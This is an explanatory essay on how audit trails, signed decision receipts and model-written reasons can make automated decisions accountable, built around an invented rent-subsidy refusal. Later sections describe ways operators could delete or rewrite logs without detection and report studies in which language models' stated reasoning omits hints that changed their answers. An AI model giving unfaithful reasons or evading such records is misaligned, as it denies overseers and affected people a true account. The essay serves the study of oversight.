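# Audit trails and explanation records for automated decisions, and whether they make machine recommendations accountable

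## What a decision record contains and what accountability asks of it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide about people, or to recommend a decision that a person then confirms. Public bodies use it in welfare, housing and immigration cases, and companies use it to grant credit and sift job applicants. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Most of these systems produce decision records. A decision record is anything kept about a single decision, such as a log entry, a code for the rule that applied, a letter giving reasons, or the name of an official who approved the result.

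The term "decision record" covers audit trails, decision receipts and stated reasons. An audit trail is a time-ordered log of the events that led to a decision and followed from it. A decision receipt is a self-contained record of a single decision, often with a cryptographic signature, that names the rule applied and the outcome. Stated reasons are an explanation in words, whether written by a person or a machine. Regulators and researchers recommend all three as aids to accountability, but how much they can contribute depends on what accountability means.

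### Accountability as a relationship

Researchers who study automated decisions often borrow their definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens about the European Union. Bovens thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

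Giving an account therefore has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges. Some consequence has to be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely handing out information, but it need not be a fine or dismissal. Many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish anyone and still obtain redress for complainants. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because an organisation can publish everything it has without any particular body having to examine it.

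A decision record supplies only part of the first stage of accountability, in which an actor provides the information it owes. The record can hold that information but doesn't oblige the actor to hand it over, and the questioning and judging that follow need people with the power to do both. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies Bovens's model to automated systems and describes a case from Australia in which an applicant asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies. Better logging would not have helped the applicant, who did not get the information because the system came from a third party and counted as protected intellectual property.

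Forums also differ in what they need. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political (parliaments, voters), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and disciplinary tribunals) and social (interest groups, clients). Cobbe and colleagues conclude that a record has to be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will read it. An engineer's trace of a program may satisfy the vendor's staff but mean nothing to a tenant. A record can obscure a decision by giving too much information as well as too little.

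It can also be hard to tell who the actor is. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people work on a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each official in proportion to what that official did. With automated decisions, the people involved also include those who bought the software, those who built it and those who wrote the rules. If a record names only the last person to handle the case, a forum is more likely to blame that person.

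### An invented record: the refused rent subsidy

The record below, including its figures, is invented. A tenant applies to a city for help with the rent. The city's system checks the application against written rules, and a statistical model then recommends approving it, refusing it, or referring it to a caseworker for a full assessment. In this case the system recommends refusal, and a caseworker confirms it.

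| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule matched | Rule 12, version 3: refuse if usual monthly household income is above $2,400 |
| Income figure and source | $2,610 a month; employer's payroll report for February |
| Options considered | Approve; refuse; refer to a caseworker. "Referral unnecessary: income data complete." |
| Model version | 4.1 |
| Sign-off | Caseworker, 9 March, 10:42 |

A sign-off is a human approval recorded against a machine recommendation. With a sign-off, the record looks thorough, and many real records contain less. But suppose February's pay included a one-time $300 payment of back pay. The tenant's usual income is then $2,310, which is below the limit, so the refusal is wrong. Every line in the table could still accurately copy the data the system held.

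### Three origins of a field

What an entry can prove depends on how it came to be there.

Software captures some entries automatically. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) calls this passive record-keeping, and distinguishes it from active record-keeping, in which a person must enter what software can't capture, such as a reason. In the rent record, the rule number, the figure of $2,610, the model version and the clock time of the sign-off were captured automatically. These entries are good evidence about the system, and a reviewer who had the rest of the application could rerun version 4.1 to check whether it produces a refusal again. But they are poor evidence about the tenant, because the log shows that the system used $2,610, not whether the tenant usually earns that amount.

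Other entries rest on the operator's word. In these, the city asserts that the figure came from a payroll report, that version 3 of the rule was in force in March, and that the person who clicked was a trained caseworker with authority to refuse. Such entries may well be true, but checking them requires evidence from outside the record, such as the employer's payslips or the published text of the rule.

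The remaining entries are written after the outcome is decided. In the rent record, this is the sentence about referral, which the system generated after it had settled on refusal. A caseworker who drafted a letter a week later would be adding the same kind of entry. Such an entry proves that a person or model offered this reason, but not that the reason is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the decision. Courts have long distrusted late reasons from human officials too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that courts in the United States review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not supply new ones.

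A single line of a decision record can mix automatically recorded data with assertions, and the sign-off is the worst case. The system records the click and its time automatically, but the implied claim that a caseworker reviewed the case is an assertion. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation from the chat window under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions holds no permission covering the message. The confirmation supports only the claim that the interface logged it under that account. Even a complete set of logs would not show what the employee understood or intended. Similarly, a sign-off recorded at 10:42 could follow twenty minutes of careful reading or two seconds in which the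 caseworker read nothing.

Automatic capture does not make a record trustworthy by itself either, because the operator usually keeps the log. Zhao argues more generally that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. In 87% of their organisations the software recorded information automatically, and 47% still kept some records by hand. Of the 100 respondents, 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data to fit their performance targets and reversing them once the audit was over. These are self-reports gathered through an online recruitment platform, so the percentages are weak evidence about organisations in general. The anecdote matters more because it shows a way of defeating an audit that a reader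 of the finished record would not notice. Cryptographic signing can make later changes to a log, or deletions from it, detectable, but it does not reveal entries that were false when written.

Brandes puts the limit in more general terms by separating four properties of a record. Conformance covers what a mechanical check can decide, such as whether any field is missing. Adequacy means that a reader could use the answers to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Fidelity means that what the record states about the decision is true, and merits concern whether the decision was right. To show how little conformance guarantees, Brandes took three made-up records and produced 164 variants, each with one defect. The standard check of a record's structure caught all 51 variants that lacked a required part and none of the other 113. It also accepted a record in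 which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all blank. Because Brandes wrote the records and planted the defects, the counts do not estimate how real records would fare. The argument holds without the counts, because a procedure that reads only the record must give the same verdict on a true record and a false one of identical form. Establishing fidelity requires inspecting the cited items or obtaining a second record from a party that the decision-maker does not control.

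Omissions are even harder to detect. If the tenant phoned in early March to explain the arrears and nobody logged it, no field in the table would show that the call was missing.

### Where the lists of fields come from

No single standard fixes what a decision record must contain. Operators assemble their lists from guidance, some of it public and some from industry. In Britain the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes six types of explanation that an organisation may owe to people affected by AI-assisted decisions. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets them out as follows:

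- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language;
- responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review;
- data: what data went into the decision, and how the system used it;
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably;
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable and secure the system is;
- impact: what effects the system and its decisions may have on the person and on society.

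Within each type, the ICO distinguishes process-based explanations, which cover how the organisation governs the system, from outcome-based ones, which cover what happened in one case. The rent record is almost entirely outcome-based. It covers rationale and data reasonably well, but responsibility only in part, because it names an approver and gives no contact for a review. It does not cover fairness, performance or impact, and a record of one decision could hardly do so, because a single refusal cannot show how the system treats tenants as a group.

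The ICO's *Documentation* advises organisations to track each update to a model, so that they can explain why one version reached a result that another might not. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which version was live that day and who approved it, but this information is scattered across build logs, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals, and the reasons for them, recorded in the same trail as the technical events.

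The options field has a different origin. The ICO's documentation list includes alternative designs for the system and why the organisation did not choose them. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), an industry body, applies the idea to individual decisions. Its *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, written for financial firms that use AI agents, recommends recording why an agent selected a tool and rejected the others and, where possible, which other decisions it considered and why it turned them down. If the tenant's record includes "referral unnecessary: income data complete", the tenant can dispute that reason as well as the refusal itself, and in this case the reason is easier to challenge.

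FINOS recommends four tiers of record-keeping, depending on the stakes. In the first, a firm keeps almost no records and documents why. In the second, it keeps enough to reconstruct what happened, but not why. In the third, the agent generates and logs its reasoning before it acts. The fourth adds full context and protection against tampering. FINOS wants firms to capture decisions as they occur instead of reconstructing them later, which the sentence in the rent record fails to do. It also concedes that some model providers hide their models' internal reasoning, so firms can't get a complete trail however much they spend. Finally, it distinguishes logs that only the operator can vouch for from logs that an outsider can verify without privileged access to the provider's systems.

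### Contesting and recourse

A refused tenant can use a record to contest the decision or to seek recourse, and the two require different information. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the city should reverse it. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's own circumstances to get a better one next time. The ICO includes both when it lists "challenging a decision" and "changing behaviour" as purposes of a rationale explanation.

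Suppose the city tells the tenant that the subsidy would have been approved if income had been $210 a month lower. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It offers clear and usable recourse, since the tenant could work fewer hours. But it is bad advice, because the tenant already qualifies and the explanation relies on the mistaken $2,610 income figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) attributes the difference between recourse and contesting a decision to the setting. Recourse presumes cooperation, in which the subject accepts the decision and the operator gives honest guidance. Contesting is adversarial, because the subject suspects an error and the operator may prefer that nobody finds it.

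*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes three kinds of evidence that would count as a good reason to reverse a decision. Each appeals to the operator's own standards.

The simplest is incorrect data. An operator may apply a decision procedure *d* to data *x′* when the true data are *x*. If the subject can prove *x*, and *d*(*x*) differs from *d*(*x′*), the operator cannot defend the decision without rejecting its own procedure. Both conditions are necessary. If the arrears had been $100 instead of $300, the usual income would be $2,510, and correcting the data would not change the decision.

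A second kind is overlooked evidence, meaning facts that would change the result but had no field in the system, such as a letter showing that the tenant's job ends in April. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and these can produce equally accurate models that disagree about a particular person. If 100 such models split 70 to 30 over a case, a model picked at random has an estimated chance of at least 30% of drawing the wrong conclusion from that person's data, assuming the data are correct. The rent record helps with the first kind of evidence because it gives the income figure and its source. For the other two kinds, the only relevant item it contains is a version number.

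The two papers partly disagree about counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations, even combined with common sense, show only that the model errs somewhere near the subject's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in data, but see more use in them when a decision depended on something it should not have. A statement such as "you would have got the interview if you had been white" is itself a ground for complaint. However, the operator chooses which counterfactuals to disclose, and those that help with recourse seldom expose discrimination. The papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions. Freiesleben and colleagues assume an operator who wants to decide correctly and will yield to evidence, which fits a well-run bank better than an agency under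 pressure to cut spending.

The caseworker's sign-off complicates matters further. Huang and Grote leave human approval to another paper, but they note that a person can misuse a sound recommendation or make up for a bad one, so the subject has to find out what the human did with the machine's output. They also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. A February payslip with the arrears itemised should easily be enough to trigger a review. Whether it is enough to overturn the decision depends on who hears the complaint and what powers they have over the city.

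## Signed decision receipts for AI agents

A tenant who obtains the city's record of a refusal still has to trust that nobody edited it afterwards. Cryptography can reduce that need for trust. Since about 2024, several developers have proposed signed decision receipts for AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out by calling tools such as databases, email and payment services. It may make many of these calls with nobody watching, and the operator often keeps the only log. The receipt designs rely mainly on well-established techniques, namely hashes, digital signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees.

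### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a sound function such as SHA-256, which most of these designs use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Someone who noted the hash of a record in March can therefore check in June that the record is still the same. Hashes are poor at hiding simple facts, though. Anyone who knew the layout of the rent record could hash it with every plausible income until one matched, so designers who want secrecy add a random value before hashing.

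A digital signature requires a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with a record to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this record. The reader must get the public key from somewhere other than the record, because a forger could sign with a new private key and enclose the matching public key. In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) considers a signature checked against an enclosed key worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance.

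A signature protects a single record. A hash chain protects the order of the records, because each one includes the hash of the record before it. Suppose the city logs three decisions. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Record | Decision | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First applicant: approve | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | The tenant: refuse, income $2,610 | 3f9a | c71e |
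| 3 | Third applicant: refuse | c71e | 08b4 |

The tenant complains about the $300 of back pay. An employee then changes the income in record 2 to $2,910, so it stays above the $2,400 limit even after the correction. The altered record hashes to, say, 5d20, but record 3 still contains the original hash, c71e, and an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. The auditor would also detect the deletion of record 2, because record 3 would then refer to a hash that no remaining record has.

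Deleting record 3 goes undetected, because records 1 and 2 still fit together and neither shows that a third existed. Farley thinks this is the most important omission to guard against, since the receipt an operator would like to hide is usually the latest. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) deleted one record at a random position in each of 2,000 trials. A bare hash chain detected 88.2% of the deletions and missed only those at the end. The exact percentage is not very informative, because a random deletion is less likely to hit the last record in a longer log, and a dishonest operator would not delete at random. Detection rose to 100% when Tallam added a periodic attestation of the chain's latest hash.

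A more careful employee could alter record 2, recompute its hash, and rewrite record 3 to match, and the new chain would still pass verification. One defence is to make each hash depend on a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check on such a log caught all 500 attempts to tamper with it, which used five methods. However, none of the methods removed the last entry, and the simulated attacker did not know the key. An operator does know it, so a keyed chain protects the city against intruders but does little to protect the tenant against the city. To protect the tenant, someone outside the city has to hold a copy of the latest hash and the number of records. Farley points out that a copy stored beside the log is useless, because whoever deletes the records can delete the copy too.

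A Merkle tree makes it easier to check one record in a long log. It hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. For the three records, with H as the hash function, the root is:

root = H( H( H(record 1), H(record 2) ), H(record 3) )

To prove that record 2 belongs to the log, the city gives the tenant the hashes of records 1 and 3. The tenant hashes record 2, combines that hash with the other two and compares the result with the published root, without seeing anyone else's application. A proof for a log of 100,000 records needs only about 17 hashes. Public logs of website certificates use such trees, and blockchains use similar structures.

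None of these techniques detects a decision that was never logged. Publishing the root only makes later changes to logged records detectable. If the city refuses the third applicant and logs nothing, the chain and its root cover only the other two decisions, and every check succeeds.

Zhao calls the first property integrity and the second completeness, and notes that auditing standards for company accounts make a similar distinction. Testing completeness requires a second record that the agent does not write and that must capture every relevant action. This could be the mail gateway's log for emails, or a separate office's register of applications received for rent decisions. An auditor then checks that each entry in either record has a match in the other. A claim about a system is therefore easier to refute than to support. If the approval log is complete for the period, one authenticated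 refusal without an approval contradicts a city's claim that caseworkers approve every refusal. Supporting that claim requires accounting for every refusal.

### Farley's access decision receipt

Farley's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit one, and this draft has no working group behind it. It expires on 2 March 2027. Farley, its only author, works at ScopeBlind, the company that makes the reference software. The format is meant mainly for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. A small program sits between the agent and the tool, checks each call against a policy and signs a receipt for the result.

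The draft defines six types of receipt. The access decision receipt is the one closest to the rent record, and Farley's example covers an agent that tried to delete a database:

| Field | Example | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | delete_database | Yes |
| Decision | deny | Yes |
| Reason code | tier_insufficient | No |
| Agent's trust level; level needed | signed-known; privileged | No |
| Policy digest | a SHA-256 hash | No |
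| Time and issuer | 22 March 2026, 14:32; key identifier | Yes |

The decision can be to allow the call, deny it, refuse it because the agent has made too many calls, or hold it for human approval. The reason code here means the agent's trust level was too low. Because the reason and the policy digest are optional, an operator can issue a valid receipt that gives no grounds for the decision. For privacy, Farley also bars the tool's arguments from the receipt, so a reader learns that an agent asked to delete a database but not which one. An operator may add a hash of the input, but the hash helps only a reader who can get the input some other way.

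An "allow" receipt records only that a policy check permitted the call. Showing that the tool ran, and with what result, requires another receipt issued afterwards.

The policy digest ties the decision to the exact text of a policy. The software hashes each policy file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and hashes the manifest. If the operator publishes the files, any reader can repeat the calculation. A city that published its files could not substitute a different rule in June and claim that the new rule had applied in March. Farley regards the digest as a mere label if the operator keeps the method of calculation private. Even a proper digest identifies only the policy the operator says it used, and cannot show that the software followed it.

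Evidence entries are also optional. Each names a kind of evidence, such as consent or identity, gives its state, such as satisfied, stale or failed, and names a source. The difficulty is that the operator writes all of it. The city could enter "income confirmed by employer" and copy in the employer's key identifier without ever contacting the employer. Farley therefore treats every entry as the signer's own claim unless it meets four conditions:

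- the source has signed the claim itself;
- the reader got the source's public key from outside the receipt;
- the reader has grounds to believe that the key belongs to someone whom the signer does not control;
- the signature is valid under that key.

Without the third condition, an operator could create a second key, give it an impressive name and use it to corroborate its own claims. Even an entry that meets all four conditions supports only the claim it contains. The source may not have seen the decision, and the same signed claim can appear in many receipts, so the reader has to judge whether the claim is recent and concerns this case.

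None of the six receipt types has a field for the options considered. Five of them cover refusals at a policy boundary, spending, the starting and stopping of agents, and two kinds of contest between agents. The closest is an entry that distinguishes a block imposed by policy from a refusal by the agent. An operator that wanted to follow FINOS and record rejected alternatives would have to define a new receipt type, which the draft allows.

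### The cost of a receipt that survives a crash

Records can also disappear by accident. An operating system normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the power fails in that moment, the record is lost, even though the agent may already have acted. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents a prototype built around this problem, called RuntimeGuard-AI V2. It checks a request against a policy, adds a record to a log and returns a signed receipt with a field showing whether the record has reached the disk. In buffered mode the system answers at once and marks the record as not yet durable, while in its two synchronised modes it waits for the disk before answering.

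Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median latency | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check, no record | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered, signed receipt | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Each record forced to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk cuts throughput by a factor of more than 110, and extra threads don't help because the system writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Still, 242 records a second is about 20 million a day, far more than any city's rent decisions would require. The slowdown matters for companies whose agents make tool calls in bulk. The benchmark used one simple pattern-matching policy on a single machine, with no language model running, so it measures the time recording adds, not the speed of a working service.

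The system later groups records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each, signs the root and links it to the previous batch. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Beshane acknowledges several gaps. The operator can suppress records before sealing, show different histories to different readers, or restore the whole log to an older state that still passes every check. The software does not verify the model name, user identity or time that callers supply. A signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, not that the model ran as described or that the policy code executed correctly. An earlier version of RuntimeGuard-AI advertised cryptographic proofs, but Beshane removed that component because it was a dummy, and says the released prototype did not reproduce the earlier performance claims.

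Anyone who has kept a receipt can challenge the operator to produce the matching record and prove that it is in a sealed batch. A decision subject, such as a tenant, could therefore use a receipt to expose a deletion that the chain alone would miss, but only if the operator hands out the receipts.

### When the operator vouches for itself

A signature made with the operator's own key stops the operator from changing a record later, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was signed. *Hearsay* (2026) therefore treats the agent's harness as the adversary. The harness is the software that sends requests to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. A separate process, outside the harness's control, logs every request to the model and every reply, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. A program then compares this log with the harness's own record. Items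 that appear only in the outside log were omitted from the harness's record, and items that appear only in the harness's record were fabricated or rewritten.

The comparison has to be mechanical, because readers who were simply given the outside log answered questions about the run no better than before. They mostly cited the agent's own words, and the log proves only that the agent produced those words.

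*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs the receipt. The agent presents a token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with the result and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts. Neither the agent nor the company that hosts it has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. In tests on a laptop, without network delays, a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify.

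Figuera finds that Farley's draft lacks all four of Sello's defining properties, including publication in a public log. However, Farley's August revision lists a working proof of concept for submitting receipts to one such log, Sigstore's Rekor. Submitting receipts there would help establish when they existed, but whoever runs the checking program would still sign them.

Sello leaves three large problems unsolved, as Figuera acknowledges:

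- **Missing receipts.** An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no trace, and its owner cannot tell this from an agent that did nothing. The public log can also return ten receipts when it holds twenty. Each of the ten will verify.
- **Collusion.** A service that cooperates with a dishonest operator can sign a false receipt. Receipts from several independent services make this harder but do not rule it out.
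- **Adoption.** Services have to choose to issue receipts, and in Figuera's account none has a reason to. Adoption in 2026 is zero. Figuera hopes that regulators will require receipts, or that payment systems will settle only with services that issue them.

Adoption matters most, because protection against collusion grows with the number of independent services that take part. Even with wide adoption, Sello would do little for the tenant directly, because the city would own the agent in the rent case and the receipts would be encrypted for the city. Figuera sketches a version that a regulator could also decrypt, but has not built it.

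### Replaying a decision and tracing a system's history

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, a framework that checks an agent's proposed action against three sets of rules: the agent's permissions, a "constitution" written by its owner, and a description of the action's effects from the site where it would take place. AgentBound applies the strictest of the three verdicts. In the paper's example, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but version 3 of the constitution calls for review, so AgentBound requires human approval. The agent signs a receipt for each decision, and the enforcement service then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature.

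The receipt refers to the exact version of each set of rules, so an auditor can retrieve those versions, rerun the check and see whether the same verdict follows. Farley's policy digest identifies the rules, whereas AgentBound also keeps the separate judgements and a structured description of the action, which makes it easier to find where a decision went wrong. But rerunning the check shows only whether the verdict follows from the recorded inputs, not whether those inputs were correct or why the agent proposed the action. The countersignature is also weaker if one company runs both the agent and the enforcement service, since that company then controls both keys. Kaul and colleagues assume an honest enforcement service and a tamper-evident store for the receipts, and have not yet published test results.

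A receipt for a single decision leaves out the history of the system that made the decision. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that runs from the choice of training data and base model through testing, deployment and later incidents. In it, people record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations (for instance, that an evaluation is complete), each under a named owner. Shared identifiers link these entries to the technical events.

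In one hypothetical case from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital uses software to draft notes after patients' visits. Months later, staff notice delays in following up abnormal test results. The trail would show which software version and prompt templates the clinicians were using, and who had approved the wider rollout. It would not show whether the software caused the delays, so the hospital would still have to review patients' charts. Ojewale and colleagues concede that, in general, a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

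However, Ojewale and colleagues overstate how well their log reveals tampering. They write that an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but their prototype is a plain hash chain. Farley's argument and Tallam's test show that such a chain does not reveal records missing from the end, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can rebuild the chain. Ojewale and colleagues do suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger versions. An outside copy of the latest hash and the record count would let an auditor detect both kinds of tampering in everything logged up to that point.

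### A valid signature on the rent-subsidy record

Suppose the city signs the tenant's record and sends the tenant a copy. If the tenant gets the city's public key from a trustworthy source, a valid signature proves that someone with the city's private key signed these entries and that the copy has not changed since. The signature adds different things to different fields in the record.

The tenant gains most from being able to check the rule. With a policy digest and a published text, the tenant can confirm that the city committed itself to version 3 of rule 12 and can read that the rule refers to *usual* monthly income. The signature does not make the rule lawful or prove that the software applied it properly.

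The only thing the signature fixes about the model is its label, "4.1". An audit trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose could connect the label to a particular file and to the person who approved it. Proving that this file produced the recommendation would take further evidence, such as a rerun that gives the same result.

Signing the sentence written afterwards about referral, "income data complete", stops the city from quietly replacing it with a better reason once the tenant complains, but doesn't make it a faithful account of the decision.

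The sign-off shows that the city's system recorded an approval at 10:42. If the caseworker had signed this exact record with a personal key, the signature would be better evidence because it would tie the approval to that key and to the record's contents, but it still would not show that the caseworker had read the record.

The city's signature on the income figure proves only that the city claims to have received $2,610 from a payroll report. A signature from the employer's payroll service would meet Farley's test. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) goes further and has each outside source sign its statement together with an identifier for the specific request and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse it in another case. The paper also warns that such a signature shows that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. In the tenant's case the statement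 would be true, because the error was treating February's pay as usual income. The decision would still be wrong even if every signature were valid and every replay returned the same refusal. But the tenant would have a figure that the city could no longer change without detection, to compare with a payslip that lists the $300 separately.

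## Reasons written by the model itself

Even a signed sentence such as "Referral unnecessary: income data complete" may not give the real reason for a decision. The record is more doubtful when a language model fills in the reason and the options considered, because it can write a plausible justification for almost any outcome. Suppose the city replaces its statistical model with a language model that reads the tenant's file, recommends refusal and writes both fields.

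### A log of computation and a text about it

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time, choosing each by carrying out billions of arithmetic operations on the text so far. An operator that runs its own model could log all those numbers. The log would accurately record the computation, but nobody could read it as a reason for refusing a subsidy. The model generates the sentence in the reason field the same way it generates any other text. It learned to write such sentences from texts in which people explain themselves, and nothing ensures that the sentence matches the arithmetic behind the recommendation.

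*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36" to something near 60. When the researchers asked for its method, the model generated a description of the one taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, 95, so checking it would not reveal that the description leaves out the lookup. Barez and colleagues call stated reasons faithful if they identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors led to the output, even if they don't list every internal step.

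Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Each new token depends on the text before it, so written reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. This is a good argument for FINOS's advice to log an agent's reasoning before it acts. But reasoning that comes first may still have no influence if the model is already likely to give a particular answer and writes steps that lead to it.

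### The planted-cue test

Researchers usually test faithfulness without looking inside the model:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. They count how many of those cases have stated reasons that mention the cue as a ground for the answer.

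The city could run this test on 1,000 applications that its model recommends approving. It would add a note to each file saying that a senior caseworker expects a refusal, which rule 12 gives no weight. If 100 recommendations change to refusal and the stated reasons mention the note in 25 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 75 records give a different reason, perhaps a missing document, so a tenant who received one would dispute the wrong reason.

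The rate counts only the decisions that the note changed. Across all 1,000 applications, the note changed 10% × (1 − 0.25) = 7.5% of the decisions without being mentioned in the model's reasons. A model that almost never followed such notes would do little damage this way, even if its reasons never mentioned them.

Chance also affects the count, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If 10 of the 1,000 applications turn into refusals when the city reruns them without the note, the note accounts for only about 90 of the changes, and the rate is nearer 25 in 90, or 28%. Someone must also decide what counts as a mention, because a record can include "The file contains a note from a senior caseworker" without giving the note as a reason for the decision. The 25% measures how the model behaves across many applications, so a tenant with a refusal letter cannot tell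 from it whether a note affected their case.

### Measured rates, 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and co-authors introduced a way to test whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and according to Barez and colleagues, their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

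Both models predate the training of models to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two newer models that had this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by planting six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard multiple-choice exams for language models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it gives the model's real reasons.

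Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Chen's study, and that the judge, itself a language model, counted more kinds of statement as acknowledging the hint. A different judging procedure applied to the same responses gave 94.8%. Because the figures for one model vary this much, a faithfulness rate means little unless it is reported with the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

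Comparing the kinds of hint is more useful, because Young used the same judge for all of them. The equivalents in the rent case are invented.

| Hint | Possible equivalent in a rent file | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | "Refused last year" | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | A senior caseworker's note | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | A status field already set to "refuse" | 69.9% |
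| The answer an automatic grader expects | A quality check that expects a refusal | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | A leaked decision from another office | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge an earlier answer or an expert's view, and case files are full of both.

Some high acknowledgment rates include cases in which the cue did not change the model's answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-4o's reasoning acknowledged a planted bias in 13% of 1,500 trials and Claude Sonnet 4's in 75% of 1,500. But the bias turned a right answer into a wrong one only 19 times for GPT-4o and 18 times for Claude. In those cases, GPT-4o's reasoning acknowledged the bias 4 times and Claude's 10 times, which is a smaller gap and rests on few cases.

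Reasoning models produce a working text and then a visible answer, and many systems store only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint changed an open-weight model's answer, across 12 models. In 55.4% of them, an acknowledgement of the hint appeared only in the working text, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither text. A city that kept only the visible answer would lose most of the acknowledgements.

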